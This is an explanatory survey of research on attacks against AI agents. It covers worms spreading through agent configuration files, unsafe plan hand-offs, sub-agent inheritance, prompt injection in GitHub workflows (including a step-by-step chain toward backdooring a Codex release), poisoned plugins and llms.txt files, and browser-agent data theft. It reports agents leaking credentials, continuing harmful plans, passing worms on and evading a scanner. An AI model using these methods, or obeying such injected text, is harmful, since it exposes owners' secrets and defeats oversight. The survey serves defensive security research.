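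| Model | Web page | Skill | Chat message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most dangerous route overall. GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most attacks through links and messages, but about nine in ten attacks through a skill succeeded, probably because changing the configuration looks like a normal part of installing one. The 82% figure may be too high for real use. The researchers list installed skill packages as part of their setup before the trials, so the figure may not account for whether an agent would choose to install a stranger's skill.

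Repeated attempts helped the attacker. Between the first attempt and the third, the success rate rose from 48% to 56% with GLM-5 and from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Infections also persisted once they took hold. In all of a further 90 trials, the instructions were still in the file after five restarts.

Some agents refused to carry out the attacker's task but passed the worm on. With Kimi-K2.5, the instructions reached the configuration file in 65% of trials and ran in 48%, but the agent sent them on in 55%. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. An operator who looks only for harmful actions would miss these agents.

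The researchers also tested the worm in chains of up to five hops. It travelled an average of 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through chat messages. Links and skill packages stay the same as agents pass them on, but a chat message goes through a model that may reword it. After a few hops, an order from a coordinator could read like a suggestion from a colleague. The projection assumes that every contact succeeds equally often, which fits links and skills better than chat messages. It is unclear how far the worm could have gone through skills, because the average was already close to the five-hop limit.

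Zhang and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and results on other benchmarks differ so much between suppliers that 63% can't serve as an estimate for all OpenClaw agents. The worm does not depend on OpenClaw. Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, has a scanner that blocked every original version of the worm. The researchers then rewrote the worm to get past the scanner, and it succeeded in 57% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

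### What stopped the worm

Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of protection on four of the models, on which the worm's average success rate had been 65%. The first was to add written warnings to the agent's own instructions. General advice to be careful lowered the rate to 55%, telling the agent to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and explicitly forbidding changes to the configuration file lowered it to 37%. Each figure comes from only 60 trials, and only the last is clearly different from the original rate. The researchers also tried to explain why the skill route succeeded more often with the second warning than with the first, but the difference was only two trials out of 20.

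They next restricted which commands the agent could run. This stopped the attacker's tasks, so the overall success rate fell to zero. But the worm still reached the configuration file in 75% of trials and was sent to other agents in 70%, because agents can edit files and send messages without running a command.

A sandbox, an isolated environment that discards its changes when the session ends, stopped all three steps. The agent could still try to edit its configuration, but the edit never reached the real file. Zhang and colleagues describe this protection as independent of the route and the task, but it depends on where the worm is stored. Morris II survived in stored emails, and the infection in *Share-Borne AI Virus* survived in documents that people exchanged. A sandbox around the agent's own files would not necessarily remove either. The sandbox presumably also prevents the agent from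 saving legitimate configuration changes, which some owners will want.

Few operators seem to use these protections. The researchers collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub and could analyse 82. Of those, none turned on the sandbox, three restricted commands, and 51 required a login to reach the agent. The login doesn't stop the worm, because it arrives in a conversation that the agent's owner has already allowed.

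The sample is weak evidence about OpenClaw users in general. Only 14 of the collected files came from active deployments, and most of the rest were templates and backups. Careful operators may also be less likely to publish their configurations. Even if the 14 were a random sample, finding no sandbox among them would be compatible with nearly one in five operators using one.

### Taking over an unfinished plan

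In the AgentWorm experiment, an agent had to agree to a stranger's request. Wu and colleagues instead studied what happens when an agent takes over work that has already gone wrong. Their benchmark has 20 scenarios, including software releases, refunds and medical messages. In each, the agent can inspect the situation before choosing a harmful or a safe action.

The researchers gave each model three versions of every scenario. In the first, the agent received a legitimate task. In the second, a user asked directly for the harmful action. In the third, the agent joined a conversation in which the user had already made that request, the preliminary checks were complete, and the harmful action was the next step. The only new message was an instruction to continue. A version of the Qwen model with weakened safety training had written the earlier messages in these conversations. The researchers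 counted harm only when the agent itself carried out the action, not when it gave a bad answer or tried and failed.

Four models did harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks and in 40% to 95% of cases with an unsafe history. Comparing unsafe histories with direct requests is more informative, because the harmful goal is the same in both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied with 40% of direct requests but continued 85% of the unsafe histories. For GLM-5.3, the rate rose from 20% to 55%. Qwen3.8-27B already complied with 90% of direct requests, so an unsafe history could raise its rate only slightly. The researchers also tested a third-party service that labelled its model GPT-5.5. Excluding runs that the provider blocked, the rate was 21% for direct requests and 53% with an unsafe history.

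To find out which part of the history mattered, Wu and colleagues cut it off at different points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm when it received about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the history, but did harm 85% of the time when it received all of it, including the harmful action ready to carry out. The smaller version of GLM-5.3 did harm in six of the 22 cases where the partial history kept a complete action, and in none of the 38 where it ended in unfinished reasoning or text. A prepared action therefore seems to influence the next agent more than a long argument for it. The test was exploratory, and DeepSeek's 60 runs with partial histories do not show that it recovered, because it never completed the safe alternative and ran out of time in 22 of them.

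The results on ordinary tasks can't establish how rarely agents go wrong on their own, because the researchers ran each scenario only once per model. No failures in 20 runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The researchers tested only one hand-off, so the results don't show whether an agent that continued a harmful plan would pass it to another.

Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups used for testing agents to see whether agents that are supposed to work separately could exchange such plans. In one, based on the coding program mini-SWE-agent, two supposedly separate environments shared a network. The researchers started a small service in one environment and read fresh information from it in the other. Another set-up, Harbor, gave each session its own network and blocked the transfer. The test shows that a path existed, but not whether an agent would have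 found it by itself, because the researchers supplied the address.

### What sub-agents inherit

An orchestrator can also spread a compromise when it creates a new agent. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined how OpenClaw creates new agents. A long-running sub-agent can receive its parent's entire chat history and tool settings, and it can fall back on the parent's login credentials. It also gets nearly all available tools, whatever its job is.

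Cai and colleagues gave a main agent a rule to read out a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. They then had it create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they sent the sub-agent a message containing the keyword, it read out the file, although nobody had told it about the rule. A hostile instruction in the main agent's memory could reach every later sub-agent in the same way. In another test, a sub-agent with an unrelated job ran a disguised program and set it to start whenever the user logged in. The researchers had turned on command-line access, which many owners do to make their agents more useful.

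A sub-agent's copy of its parent's memory does not change when the parent's memory does. If an operator deletes a hostile instruction from the parent, existing sub-agents can therefore keep following it. One sub-agent also shut down another when told to in a chat, even though neither was in charge of the other. An attacker could use this to remove an agent that watches for attacks.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the problems with models from five other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, and conclude that the fault lies in the program around the model. The design of that program clearly matters, but the paper gives no success rates, so it can't show whether a stronger model would make the attacks less likely to succeed. Two other programs, Hermes and Agent Zero, limit what a sub-agent inherits by starting it with instructions written for its job and passing on less of the parent's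 memory. Neither program strictly limits a sub-agent's tools to what the job requires.

In the inheritance problem, a sub-agent receives too much of its parent's memory and authority. This is almost the reverse of the problem in Wang and Mannby's experiment, where the orchestrator received too little of the evidence that its sub-agent had read. The two remedies are compatible, because a sub-agent can send back the source it relied on without ever having held the parent's passwords or old conversations.

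### Instructions, false facts and unfinished plans

These attacks pass different things from agent to agent, so a defence against one may not work against another. Morris II and AgentWorm pass on an instruction that the receiving agent has to obey and reproduce, so training models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources targets how these worms spread. Rewording the instruction also hinders its spread, as it did with the chat messages that faded.

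A false fact contains no instruction for an agent to refuse, and it doesn't need to copy itself because research agents and aggregators are built to pass on facts. A short summary may even help the attacker by keeping the false claim and dropping the signs of forgery. Catching the forgery requires checking the original source, which works only if the source is available and the forgery has a visible flaw. When Wang and Mannby removed both flaws from the forged correction, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 runs on its own, and GPT-5.6 Sol in all 180.

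An unfinished plan is even harder to judge by its content, because everything the earlier agent reported may be true. In the Tencent scenarios, the results of the preliminary checks were genuine and only the proposed action was wrong, so an agent that verified every fact could still carry out that action. The agent would also have to check whether the person it now works for has authorised it. Wu and colleagues recommend a new authorisation check whenever one agent takes over from another.

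A model's resistance to one kind of attack may not predict its resistance to others. Wang and Mannby compared 18 models in a simulation and found that those that best resisted another agent's unsupported claim tended to accept a forged document most often (rank correlation −0.76). GPT-5.6 Sol never accepted the unsupported claim and always accepted the forged document. Preferring documents to unsupported claims is usually sensible, but it gives attackers a reason to forge documents.

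All of these experiments also begin after something has already gone wrong. The researchers planted the forgery and forced the delegation, infected the first agent, or wrote the unsafe history. Their success rates are therefore conditional on exposure, and the risk to a company depends just as much on how often exposure happens. Suppose that a company's agents answer 10,000 questions a year from shared files and hand a tenth of them to a weaker model. If one in a thousand of those involves a forgery as effective as the combined one was against Claude Code, the company gets a false answer about once every two and a half years. If an attacker can plant forgeries for one in ten, it gets about 42 a year. (Apart from the 42% failure rate, these numbers are invented.)

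Real success rates could be higher or lower than those in the laboratory. The AgentWorm messages followed fixed templates, and a determined attacker would keep improving them. On the other hand, nobody was watching the test agents, and researchers have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that doesn't. The longest chain on unmodified software was five hops, on one computer with one team in charge of every agent. The only outbreak among a million agents was in a simulation where they all ran the same model. None of these experiments tested whether an attack could cross between organisations that use different models, permissions and monitoring.

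## Tests on real software pipelines

Open-source projects usually publish their workflows along with their code, so researchers can look for weak points in real pipelines without attacking anyone who relies on them. Most of this research concerns GitHub, the largest site for developing software in public, and its CI/CD system, GitHub Actions. The flaw researchers keep finding there is that a workflow copies text any stranger can post, such as the title of a bug report, into the prompt of an agent that holds a tool or credential the stranger lacks.

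Aikido, a security company, named this pattern PromptPwnd in December 2025. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a case at Google, which used an agent to sort bug reports about Gemini CLI, its own coding agent. The agent could run only four commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on bug reports. But the workflow also gave it three credentials, including a token for Google's cloud services. Daelman filed a bug report with instructions for the agent to copy two of the credentials into the report's text, and the agent did so using its permitted edit command. On a public project, anyone could have read them.

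Google's developers had passed the report's text to the workflow in a way that stops the computer from running it as a command. This standard protection against older workflow attacks doesn't help here because the model still reads the text. Daelman worked on a private copy of the project with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido reporting it.

According to CyberScoop, Daelman claims that this was the first evidence that prompt injection can affect real software projects on sites like GitHub. The workflow was real, but the attack ran on a copy. Aikido also counts at least five Fortune 500 companies among those affected, without naming them. It sells a product that looks for such flaws, and Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows have a confirmed route for an attack. Another security company reached a similar conclusion in Wiz's *The (In)security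 Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, which describes widespread mistakes in projects with more than 200,000 GitHub stars between them. (Stars are bookmarks, and a few popular projects could account for most of that total.)

### How common the flaw is

Neither company's findings show what share of workflows have the flaw. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) estimated that share in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* by scanning 13,392 workflows that use AI, from 10,792 projects.

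Their scanner uses taint analysis, a technique that marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program. It works like this:

1. The scanner marks text that outsiders control, such as bug reports, comments and the names of proposed changes.
2. It draws a graph of the workflow and follows the marked text from step to step.
3. If marked text enters a model's prompt, the scanner also marks everything the model writes in response, since an attacker may have influenced it.
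4. It flags the workflow if marked text reaches an agent that has tools, or if a later script uses the model's marked output to run a command or change the project's page.
5. It drops the workflow again if some setting keeps strangers from starting it. A sentence in the prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions doesn't count.

The scanner found an open path in 881 workflows, but 362 of those had a setting that kept strangers out. Wang and colleagues checked the remaining 519 by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows. In 419 of the 496, a model wrote text, such as a summary of a bug report, and a later script used it without adequate safeguards. These 419 cases did not involve an agent with tools.

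"Exploitable" here means only that the workflow files leave a route from a stranger's text to an action that uses the project's authority. The 3.7% does not account for how often a model would follow the stranger's instructions. It also covers very different kinds of harm. In 307 cases the attacker could get the workflow to run a command or use a tool, but in others the worst outcome was a wrong label on a bug report.

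Some of the workflows may not be in use. Of the 496 flaws, 343 were new. Wang and colleagues prioritized reporting the 187 that were in projects with at least one star or one successful workflow run. The other 156 were presumably in projects with neither.

The scan also misses real flaws. Wang and colleagues found 13 among 400 workflows that only other scanners had flagged. The scan may miss more in workflows where the agent fetches a bug report itself. Wang and colleagues recommend this design, in which the workflow passes on only the report's number. Their scanner would find no untrusted text in the prompt, but the agent would still read the report. Daelman found that an attacker who could start a Claude Code workflow could almost always get it to leak a powerful token, even when Claude gathered the hostile text with its own tools.

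The flaw is far more common with some products than with others. Developers usually add AI to a workflow through an action, which is a ready-made step that someone else maintains. Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives these rates:

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
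| Google's Gemini CLI action | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code base action | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| OpenAI's Codex action | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The two actions with the lowest rates are the only two in the table that can check who started the workflow. By default, neither runs for people who lack permission to change the project's code. Anthropic's base action has no such check, and its rate is about 35 times that of the main Claude Code action. The check probably explains much of this gap, but perhaps not all of it, because developers who choose the base action may differ in other ways.

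Part of GitHub's high rate comes from developers copying a template that GitHub published for summarising new bug reports. The template put the model's summary directly into a command. GitHub corrected it in February 2026, but that didn't change the copies developers had already made, and 93 of the 519 flagged workflows still used the old version. This is a small-scale common-cause failure in which the shared component is example code.

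### Live runs and simulators

Whether an attack on one of these workflows succeeds also depends on the model and the machine that runs it. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) therefore ran real workflows in projects that they created for the tests and then deleted. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one serious attack succeeded against each company's agent.

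Researchers more often test agents in simulators, which intercept an agent's commands and return invented results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs on 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which succeeded live. The best simulator, AgentDojo, predicted four of the 14 successes and also predicted eight that did not happen. The other two, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted no successes, but they agreed with the live results on 80% of the combinations because most of the attacks failed live.

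The simulators missed attacks mainly because they don't reproduce how GitHub stores credentials. Before the agent starts, a standard step copies the project's code onto the machine and, by default, leaves the project's access token in a settings file next to the code. An agent that follows an attacker's instruction to read this file finds the token on a real machine, but the file doesn't exist in a simulator, so the attack counts as a failure. The simulators also raised false alarms because real machines hide some secrets from the agent and block many outside connections, and the simulators don't.

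Even a live test can mislead if it starts from the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack in which a misleading test result would get an agent to replace an official release with unreviewed code. The attack worked all five times from the project owner's account. The workflow never started from a stranger's account, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for, and Isbarov and colleagues dropped the attack from their results.

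### Instructions that arrive with the code

The attacks that worked on the most models used an instruction file. Coding agents look for standing instructions from a project's owners in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. When a stranger proposes a change to the code (a pull request), the workflow copies the changed project for the agent to review. If the stranger has added an instruction file, the agent loads it as if the owners had written it.

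In one test, the pull request contained a security check with a deliberate weakness, and the instruction file included an instruction to leave such code to another team. Claude, the reviewer, approved of how the code handled the check and raised only minor points. Without the file, it reported the weakness. This attack only requires the reviewer to overlook something, so the attacker needs no credential or command.

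The table shows how many attacks succeeded when the instructions arrived in the text of a pull request or bug report, and when they arrived in an instruction file.

| Model | Text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
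| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text, but only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted those in the files. Training a model to distrust strangers does little good if the surrounding program presents a stranger's file as the owner's. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results may overstate the current risk. Isbarov and colleagues also ran each attack only five times. Each attack had the same outcome every time, but five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

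Two of the file attacks on Claude Code also succeeded in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, which are sites for sharing code and models, so the problem isn't specific to GitHub.

All these tests assume that the agent reviews strangers' contributions before a person approves the run. For the Gemini workflow, Isbarov and colleagues also changed the trigger to one that gives strangers' pull requests access to the project's secrets. Some projects do use that trigger, which GitHub (2026) calls one of the most commonly misused. In June 2026, GitHub released a version of its code-copying step that does not run in common dangerous combinations with that trigger.

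Isbarov and colleagues also tested defences against the nine attacks that used pull requests. Configuring the copying step not to save the token stopped three of them and disrupted none of five ordinary review tasks. Two more measures, restricting the agent's commands and removing all Markdown files (the format of the instruction files), left only two attacks working but broke one of the ordinary tasks. The remaining attacks were a fake audit notice that led the reviewer to approve bad code and a very long pull request that ran up the owner's bill. Refusing to review strangers' work stopped both, but the project then loses automated review of outside contributions.

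### From a bug report to the Codex package

None of the GitInject attacks went as far as publishing software. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, describe a chain that could. Developers download the official Codex package millions of times a month. Worty and Madder work for Depi, which sells supply-chain security software and found the entry point with its own product. The chain relies on one misplaced trust after another:

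1. OpenAI's project let anyone start a labelling agent by filing a bug report, and the workflow put the text of the report into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent treated that text as instructions and ran commands for the attacker inside a sandbox.
3. The sandbox blocked ordinary network connections but left open a debugging channel to the GitHub program that manages the job. That program accepted connections from the agent's side of the sandbox.
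4. The program's memory held two access tokens that the workflow had kept out of the agent's own environment.
5. With those tokens, the attacker could plant a file in the cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. A build workflow with more permissions would trust the file and run it.
6. The attacker could then create a fake release of Codex. When a maintainer deleted it, the deletion would start a workflow that the attacker had prepared. That workflow could obtain a short-lived identity token, which the package registry npm accepts as proof that an upload comes from the official project.

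Worty and Madder write that they gained control over what OpenAI could publish, and add, "Not a demo package. Not a test environment." Antipov (2026) gives a more limited account in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article on a Russian security news site. According to Antipov, Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, and did not confirm that it could release a malicious version. That final step is therefore an inference from what the tokens would have allowed.

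There are also doubts about two of the links. OpenAI's public settings gave the agent a read-only sandbox, but Depi tested the escape in one that let the agent write files. GitHub also restricted the cache in June 2026. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a workflow may no longer write to the cache of a project's main branch if people without permission to change the code can start it. That seems to include a workflow that starts when a stranger files a bug report. Worty and Madder began working together about six months before they published, so they may have found the route before GitHub restricted it. Antipov concludes that the whole chain has not been fully proven to work against OpenAI's original settings.

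OpenAI treated the entry point as a real flaw. Antipov reports that OpenAI corrected the settings and replaced the agent with a call to a model that can't run commands. A malicious bug report might still cause that model to choose the wrong label, but it can't use the model to get into the machine. OpenAI paid an initial reward of $1,000 and was still reviewing the final amount in mid-November. Nobody has found a malicious version of the official package, and Codex users don't need to do anything.

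Wang and colleagues had flagged the same workflow months before Depi found the entry point, and they list their report as acknowledged. If two teams found the entry point independently, an attacker with a scanner could have found it too.

Researchers reached OpenAI's own code through an ordinary software flaw, without prompt injection. According to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026), they uploaded a malicious image to a forum, moved from there into OpenAI's login system, and reached an internal project through a connected Codex account. The agent made the forum flaw more damaging because someone had already given its account access to the code.

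### From one chain to likely harm

A chain like Depi's is evidence that a route existed, or nearly existed, in one project at one time, but we can infer little from it about how many other projects have one. Wang and colleagues found that a stranger could get a command run or a tool used in 307 of the workflows they scanned, or 2.3%. Nobody has measured how many of these also lead to a release. Probably far fewer do, since the Codex chain needed several more steps and one change by GitHub may have been enough to break it.

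An average is a poor guide to the danger because attackers choose their targets. The 440 projects with confirmed flaws have about 421,000 stars in total, and Codex accounts for 18% of those. Many of the others are tiny, and compromising them would harm hardly anyone. Finding the valuable ones takes little computing time. Once Wang and colleagues had collected the workflows, their scanner went through all of them in 12 minutes on one server. Attacks will therefore probably lead to a small number of serious compromises among popular projects. At Cline, an attacker has already got from a bug report to a published package.

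Small projects may also stay vulnerable for longer. Google and OpenAI repaired their workflows after a report, but 102 of the 187 cases that Wang and colleagues prioritised were in projects with no private way to report a flaw. By the time of publication, the team had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. The number of workflows with agents seems to be growing fast. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that mention the Claude Code action, compared with 5,212 in the earlier scan. However, the two teams searched in different ways.

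### Guidance files with dead links

The security firm Pandex observed agents already in use, whereas the tests described so far used copies, disposable projects or the text of workflows. Many companies now publish an llms.txt file on their websites, which tells AI agents how to install and use a product. According to *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* in Tom's Hardware, Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misspelled, outdated or relocated. Some web addresses in the files had also expired, so anyone could register them.

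Pandex published its own programs under such names. The programs contacted Pandex when someone ran them, and the first contact came after four minutes. According to Pandex, agents at well-known Fortune 500 companies were among those that ran its code. It also found one case in which someone had already used the trick to spread real malware.

As with Wang and Mannby's forged records, there was no hidden instruction for the agent to refuse. It followed a real supplier's own guidance, but a stranger had since taken the package name given there. The safeguard has to come after the agent reads the guidance, for instance by checking who owns the package or by running it where it can't reach anything valuable.

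This is more direct evidence about real companies than a test on a copy, but it doesn't show how much damage an attack could do. That depends on where the agent runs the stranger's program. An empty sandbox contains nothing to steal, but running the program on a developer's laptop may expose every credential stored there. A first contact within minutes also doesn't prove that an agent ran the program, because security scanners automatically download and run new packages.

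### One mistake in four coding agents

Coding agents can also install plugins. To keep a plugin's owner from replacing good code with bad, the agents' marketplaces pin each plugin to one reviewed version, identified by a 40-character fingerprint of the code. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports that researchers at Air Security got around this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's project could give different code a name identical to the fingerprint. The agent would then install that code, without the victim clicking on anything, and report that nothing was wrong.

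Plugin4Shell is a common-cause weakness, and it shows a limit to the advice to buy from several suppliers. A company that used all four agents, with models from different makers, would have had the same weakness in each. All four teams had assumed that requesting a version guaranteed getting it. The cause was not a shared piece of code, since Gemini CLI failed in a slightly different way from the others, by fetching the right version and then letting other code replace it.

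The weakness alone would not have caused many companies to fail at once. An attacker would first have to control a plugin, by writing one that people wanted or taking over someone else's. The attacker could then reach only the agents that used that plugin, though a popular one could be used by many agents.

The fix is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ. By September 21, 2026, four days after Air Security published the flaw, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, but Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not. Google has decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, so anyone who keeps using it with plugins will remain exposed.

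## Evidence on agents that browse the web

People log their browser agents in to several sites at once so that the agents can work across them, which undoes a separation between sites that ordinary browsers enforce. Attacks on these agents therefore don't depend on the kind of accidental gap that an attacker needs to get from a bug report to a software release, such as a token that developers stored where the wrong workflow can read it.

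Browsers keep sites' data separate through the same-origin policy, which prevents code from one origin (roughly, a site's address) from reading data that belongs to another. The policy applies to code inside pages, not to the user, who can read a bank balance on one site and type it into another. A browser agent has the same freedom. The news site Forkast describes an attack called Intent Collision that exploits this freedom, so the attacker doesn't need to break through the browser's protections.

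### From a page to the user's accounts

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tests of several browsers with built-in agents. The security firm doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. Its attacks across sites had three steps:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise a page or document that contains a stranger's instructions. The agent reads them along with everything else.
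2. The agent follows the instructions to a site where the user is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the user's stored credential, so the site shows the agent the user's private data.
3. The agent sends some of that data out in a web request that the attacker can observe. Limiting the agent to approved sites didn't prevent this, because the researchers found indirect ways to get the data out.

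In the published examples, the agent revealed the user's name from a logged-in site and the user's location, which it inferred from personalised search results. In another attack, the agent silently logged the user in to an account that belonged to the attacker, who could then collect whatever the user entered there.

Email is probably the most valuable account for an attacker to reach, since many other services send password resets to it. Shared documents may hold a company's plans or passwords. Payments are likely to be harder to make, because many banks ask for a second confirmation on the user's phone, although a shop with a stored card may not. The tests described here reached messages, documents, calendars and login details, but none moved money.

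Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would list every site whose content the agent has read in the current session. While the list is empty, the agent could contact any site. With one site on the list, it could contact only that site. With two or more, it could make no requests, because nobody could tell which site's text had influenced it.

This rule would stop the attack at the second step. It would still let a hostile page collect anything the user had already told the agent in the chat, since the agent could keep contacting that page's own site. It would also prevent the agent from comparing prices at two shops or copying a date from an email into a calendar on another site, and many people use these agents for such tasks.

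### Later sessions and other people

A compromise can do more harm if it lasts after the user closes the tab, and memory is one way for it to last. In 2025, the browser security company LayerX showed that a hostile page could use a person's logged-in session to write instructions into ChatGPT's memory. The memory is tied to the account, so the instructions followed the user to other devices and stayed until someone deleted them. The attack began with an ordinary forged web request, which the model had no chance to refuse. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, also includes poisoned memory among attacks that four research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

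A compromise can spread to other people through messages. Trail of Bits sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram account. When the account's owner asked the agent to summarize the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them out. The attacker only had to send a message, not set up a website. The same weakness affects any site that displays other people's text, including Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia.

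If the agent had a tool for using the page, it could also send the data through the Instagram chat. That gives an attacker most of what a worm needs, because the agent could forward the hostile message to the user's contacts. Each contact whose agent reads messages would then be exposed, as with the emails in the Morris II experiment. An agent with permission to edit a shared document could similarly leave instructions there for a colleague's agent. But Trail of Bits attacked one account at a time and did not build a worm.

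### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas were among the first widely available browsers of this kind. The day after Atlas came out in October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI had given few details about how it was handling prompt injection. OpenAI's head of security then posted a longer account. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) called it the most detailed so far. The Day After AI's *AI Browsers Exposed* reported that Comet and Atlas shared significant injection flaws.

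LayerX tested both browsers and four other products with an attack it named BioShocking, after a video game. The agent visits a page with a puzzle in which wrong answers count as correct. According to SecurityWeek, the agent learns that it must break the rules to continue, and in the last step it opens the user's work GitHub account and copies login credentials. All six products copied the credentials. LayerX reported the flaw to the developers one by one, and the attack became public around the end of June 2026. The dates below come from eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI*, and the outcomes come from that article and The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*.

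| Product | Reported to developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | October 20, 2025 | Perplexity closed the report without acting |
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 30, 2025 | OpenAI fixed it |
| Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser | October 30, 2025 | No reply |
| Claude extension for Chrome | January 26, 2026 | Anthropic's patch failed, according to LayerX |

TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection* describes the stolen credentials as real, but LayerX had put them in a file in its own test environment. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, accordingly refers to potential harm. The six-out-of-six result shows that LayerX found a way into each product, not how often the attack succeeds. The tests used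 models from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic has since released several that resist injection much better.

More worryingly, the developers of four of the six products did not fix them afterwards, so improvements at the leading companies may not reach everyone who uses a browser agent. LayerX recommends that an agent ask permission before it copies data from a logged-in account, which would stop this particular attack if the user read the question. Trail of Bits warns that with a similar safeguard, in which users review text before an agent reads it, many would approve long documents without looking.

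The July 2026 finding on Claude for Chrome concerned forged clicks, not prompt injection. Constantin reports that Manifold Security, another security firm, found that the extension waits for a click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks but never checks that a person made the click. A different extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because Claude then reads the data silently.

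To exploit this, an attacker first has to get a hostile extension into the user's browser, which is much harder than getting an agent to read a page. But even a model that resisted every injection would not protect the user, because the request appeared to Claude to come from its user. The fault was in ordinary code that accepted the click.

### Success rates that developers publish

Anthropic has published the most about injection against browser agents. In August 2025, when it began a trial of Claude for Chrome, 23.6% of attacks across 123 test cases succeeded against the agent acting autonomously without extra safeguards (Willison, 2025). Anthropic later tested the extension with Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. About 1% of attacks succeeded against the version it was about to release, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back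 as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as still a meaningful risk.

The figures since then haven't fallen steadily. VentureBeat gives a rate of 31% before safeguards for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. For Opus 5, a few months later, the rate was zero in 129 scenarios. The jump from 1% to 31% probably reflects the missing safeguards and a stronger attacker more than a worse model. Test conditions may also partly explain the drop to zero, since The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune "in its own software", which suggests that Anthropic's product safeguards were on, though Anthropic's card for Opus 5 does list browsing among the areas with the largest gains. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and that limit applies only to attacks as good as the ones Anthropic used.

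Agents that operate a computer through its screen are similar to browser agents, and Anthropic has tested them too. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card of February 2026 reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rates for 200 attempts match 11 and eight tasks out of 14. Anthropic also used 14 tasks in its later test of Sonnet 5, where an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in four. If the tasks were the same, the newer model did better than the older one did with safeguards, but 14 tasks are too few to show precisely how much better.

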